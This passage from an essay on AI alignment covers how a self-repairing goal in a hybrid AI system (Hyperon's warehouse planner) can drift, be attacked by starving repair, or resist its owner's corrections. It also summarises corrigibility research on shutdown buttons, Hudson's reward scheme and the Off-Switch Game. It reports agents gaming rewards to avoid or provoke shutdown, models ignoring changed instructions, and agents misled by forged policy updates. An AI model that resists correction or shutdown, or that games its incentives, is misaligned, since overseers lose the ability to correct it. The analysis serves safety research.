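For six weeks the second planner loses only one part a week, which would be easy to overlook. In the seventh week, the damage passes 20 parts before repair begins, so repair no longer works and the rest of the support disappears within a month.

The gate should therefore compare each proposed change with the system's present capacity for repair. A change that is safe for a healthy system may be dangerous for a damaged one. The gate can allow a change that doesn't bring the system closer to its goal, provided there is enough time to recover from it. The first planner repairs 6 parts a week and forgets 2, so it needs three weeks to recover from a disruption of 12 parts if it makes no other changes.

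A limit on drift protects a goal only if the limit is low enough. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for keeping self-improving systems aligned, models expected drift as L × (current drift + μ), where μ is the average improvement per cycle and L is how strongly changes in quality carry over into drift. When L is below 1, drift settles at Lμ/(1 − L). With μ = 5, that is 7.5 for L = 0.6 but 495 for L = 0.99. When L is 1 or more, the model predicts instability. If these units were parts of the planner's goal, a drift of 495 would be far beyond repair, even though it is stable.

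### Who pays for the repairs?

In Hyperon, repair would have to compete for attention with the system's other work. Packing crates earns credit every day, while repairing a goal may earn nothing until something goes wrong. An attacker could therefore weaken a goal without altering it directly, by keeping other modules so busy that repair gets too little attention. In the table, losing two repairs a week is enough to weaken the goal. Goertzel concludes that the system must guarantee repair a minimum share of resources instead of leaving it to the internal market.

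That guarantee also needs protection. If the budget, the repair rules or the query that calculates the dial is an ordinary entry, any module can change it. A regrowing goal therefore still needs a fixed core, though the core holds the means of repair rather than the goal itself.

Repairs may also lead to different results depending on which memories survive. Breakage reports might restore the goal "goods must arrive undamaged", while customers' ratings at the door might produce "deliver quickly". Goertzel proposes automatically checking every way the repair rules can overlap, to make sure they all restore the same goal. He argues that if they don't, the system never had one definite value.

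A dial that counts missing parts and broken links has the same weakness as a locked sentence, because it can read zero even when the meaning of "fragile" has changed. The system may also assess its own condition poorly. The OmegaClaw agent in Goertzel's account of the belief audit found none of its inflated beliefs by itself. The dial should therefore be checked against something outside the system, such as a count of broken goods.

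### Deleting a goal to see whether it returns

Goertzel proposes copying an agent into an isolated test environment and damaging the copy in controlled ways. Researchers would delete the sentence stating the goal, erase supporting memories or cut the goal's links to action, then record whether and how quickly the goal returned. A graph of recovery time against damage would show the goal's "regenerative depth", the amount and kinds of damage it can recover from. To test this measure, they would leave some kinds of damage out of the measurement and check whether it predicted recovery from them.

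He wrote that the experiments would happen soon, and that one OmegaClaw agent with one monitored value would be enough for a first measurement. He reported no results in his post from the week after the AGI-26 conference, and none seem to have appeared since. No one has yet measured the regenerative depth of any Hyperon system.

An arbitrary goal, such as packing blue items first, would test an agent's memory better than a goal like "be honest". If researchers delete "be honest" from an agent built on a language model, the model may write it back because its training favoured honesty, which would reveal little about the agent's memory. Chen's contrast between general safety norms and house rules also supports using an arbitrary goal.

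### When the damage is a correction

Suppose the warehouse starts selling cheap garden pots, and the owner changes the goal from "goods must arrive undamaged" to "goods must arrive by Friday, and small chips are acceptable". This edit changes one of the 40 supporting parts. The other 39 still support the old goal, so the repair rules restore it over the weekend.

A reader's comment on Goertzel's post objects that the dial registers movement away from the present goal but cannot show whether the movement is damage or a justified revision. Regenerative depth then measures resistance to correction as well as to damage. In the planner, a correction would have to remove more than 20 parts to keep the repair process from undoing it. The gate could make things worse because it refuses large changes while the system is badly damaged, which may be when the owner most needs to make one.

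An agent's history can outweigh a correction even without repair rules. This is apparently why two models kept pursuing profit after Menon and colleagues changed their instructions.

Another reader points out that repairing one value may damage others. Restoring the goal of keeping goods undamaged might bring back heavy plastic wrapping and undo progress on reducing waste. With limited resources, the system may be unable to return to its original balance of goals.

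Goertzel would let goals change, as long as the changes are neither accidental nor unsupervised. His later post leaves revising a system's motives to people. But the repair mechanism also needs a way to recognise such a revision, which the dial does not provide.

### Can a system want to keep a goal and accept correction?

Research on corrigibility, a system's acceptance of correction, starts from the conflict between these two aims. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to keep that goal, because it is less likely to be achieved once the agent stops pursuing it. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates through designated channels. Such updates may be needed because someone specified the goal badly, the system learned it wrongly, or people's wishes changed.

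Soares and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 with the example of a shutdown button. The agent must do its job well, but shut down when someone presses the button. It must neither prevent the press nor cause it, and it must make sure that any new agents it creates have the same shutdown behavior. This last requirement is hard to meet for a hybrid system, which produces new programs every hour and a new version of its network every weekend.

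Simple rewards tend to break one of these requirements. In Hudson's example, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a nearby button disables such requests. If the designer penalises refusing a request, the agent takes a detour to press the button. If the designer instead rewards accepting one, the agent returns to the tile to trigger more requests.

Hudson's solution gives the agent a free option to refuse any update, so it has no reason to spend effort on preventing one. The agent then receives a reward for each action equal to what that action would be worth under the original goal *if it refused updates*, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them:

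reward = value of the action with refusal + δ if the agent accepts

For example, suppose going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses and 6 if it accepts, because a shutdown might stop it on the way. Pressing the button first is worth 8. Under the original goal, the agent goes straight and refuses. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight and accepting earns 10.1, going straight and refusing earns 10, and pressing the button earns at most 8.1, so the agent goes straight and accepts. It must consider only the immediate reward, or it would again have a reason to protect its future rewards.

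Hudson proves that this makes a goal corrigible without reducing performance, for goals that place no value on their own survival. The performance guarantee also requires that the same action lead to the same outcome whichever goal the agent holds. Experiments in small grid worlds and with prompts for language models had encouraging results, but they tested single agents, and a shared store violates the proof's assumptions. Other modules read the goal entry, so changing it can alter the outcome even if the search module does the same thing. The proof also assumes that the agent loses something by preventing an update, but the planner's repair rules restore the old goal automatically. The old goal could therefore return even if the planner has every incentive to accept the owner's edit.

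Another approach makes the agent uncertain about what people want. Hudson cites the Off-Switch Game, in which an agent tries to serve a person's wishes but is unsure what they are, so it treats a shutdown request as useful information. The planner could likewise treat the owner's edit as evidence about the right goal. But the 39 older entries are evidence too, and the edit would need enough weight to override them. Hudson notes that the approach also assumes the agent is already trying to do what the person wants, which is itself a difficult problem.

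### Repairing towards the corrected goal

For a regrowing goal to be correctable, the owner's changes must reach the repair process as well as the goal entry. In the planner, that would involve four steps:

1. The correction arrives through a channel that no module can write to, so that the system can distinguish it from damage or an edit by another module.
2. The system measures the dial against the new goal before it runs any more repairs.
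3. It uses provenance records to find what supported the old goal. Reports of broken mugs remain true and stay in the store, but the repair rules no longer derive the old goal from them. Programs need rescoring and networks may need retraining.
4. The gate lets an authorised correction through even if the system is badly damaged, and makes time for repairs afterwards.

The third step is the hardest, because records do not show exactly how the old goal shaped a network's weights. In the first step, the channel must verify who sent the correction, since forged policy updates misled some of Chen's agents. Even a verified sender may have been misled by a module into sending the correction, and the channel cannot detect this.

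Goertzel's deletion experiment could test much of this with one addition. Researchers would make the same change to the goal in two groups of copies, using the owner's channel in one group and an ordinary module in the other. After several weeks of normal operation, the first group should still have the new goal and the second should have returned to the old one. If both groups returned to the old goal, the system would be resisting its owner. If neither did, the goal would not be protected from the other modules.
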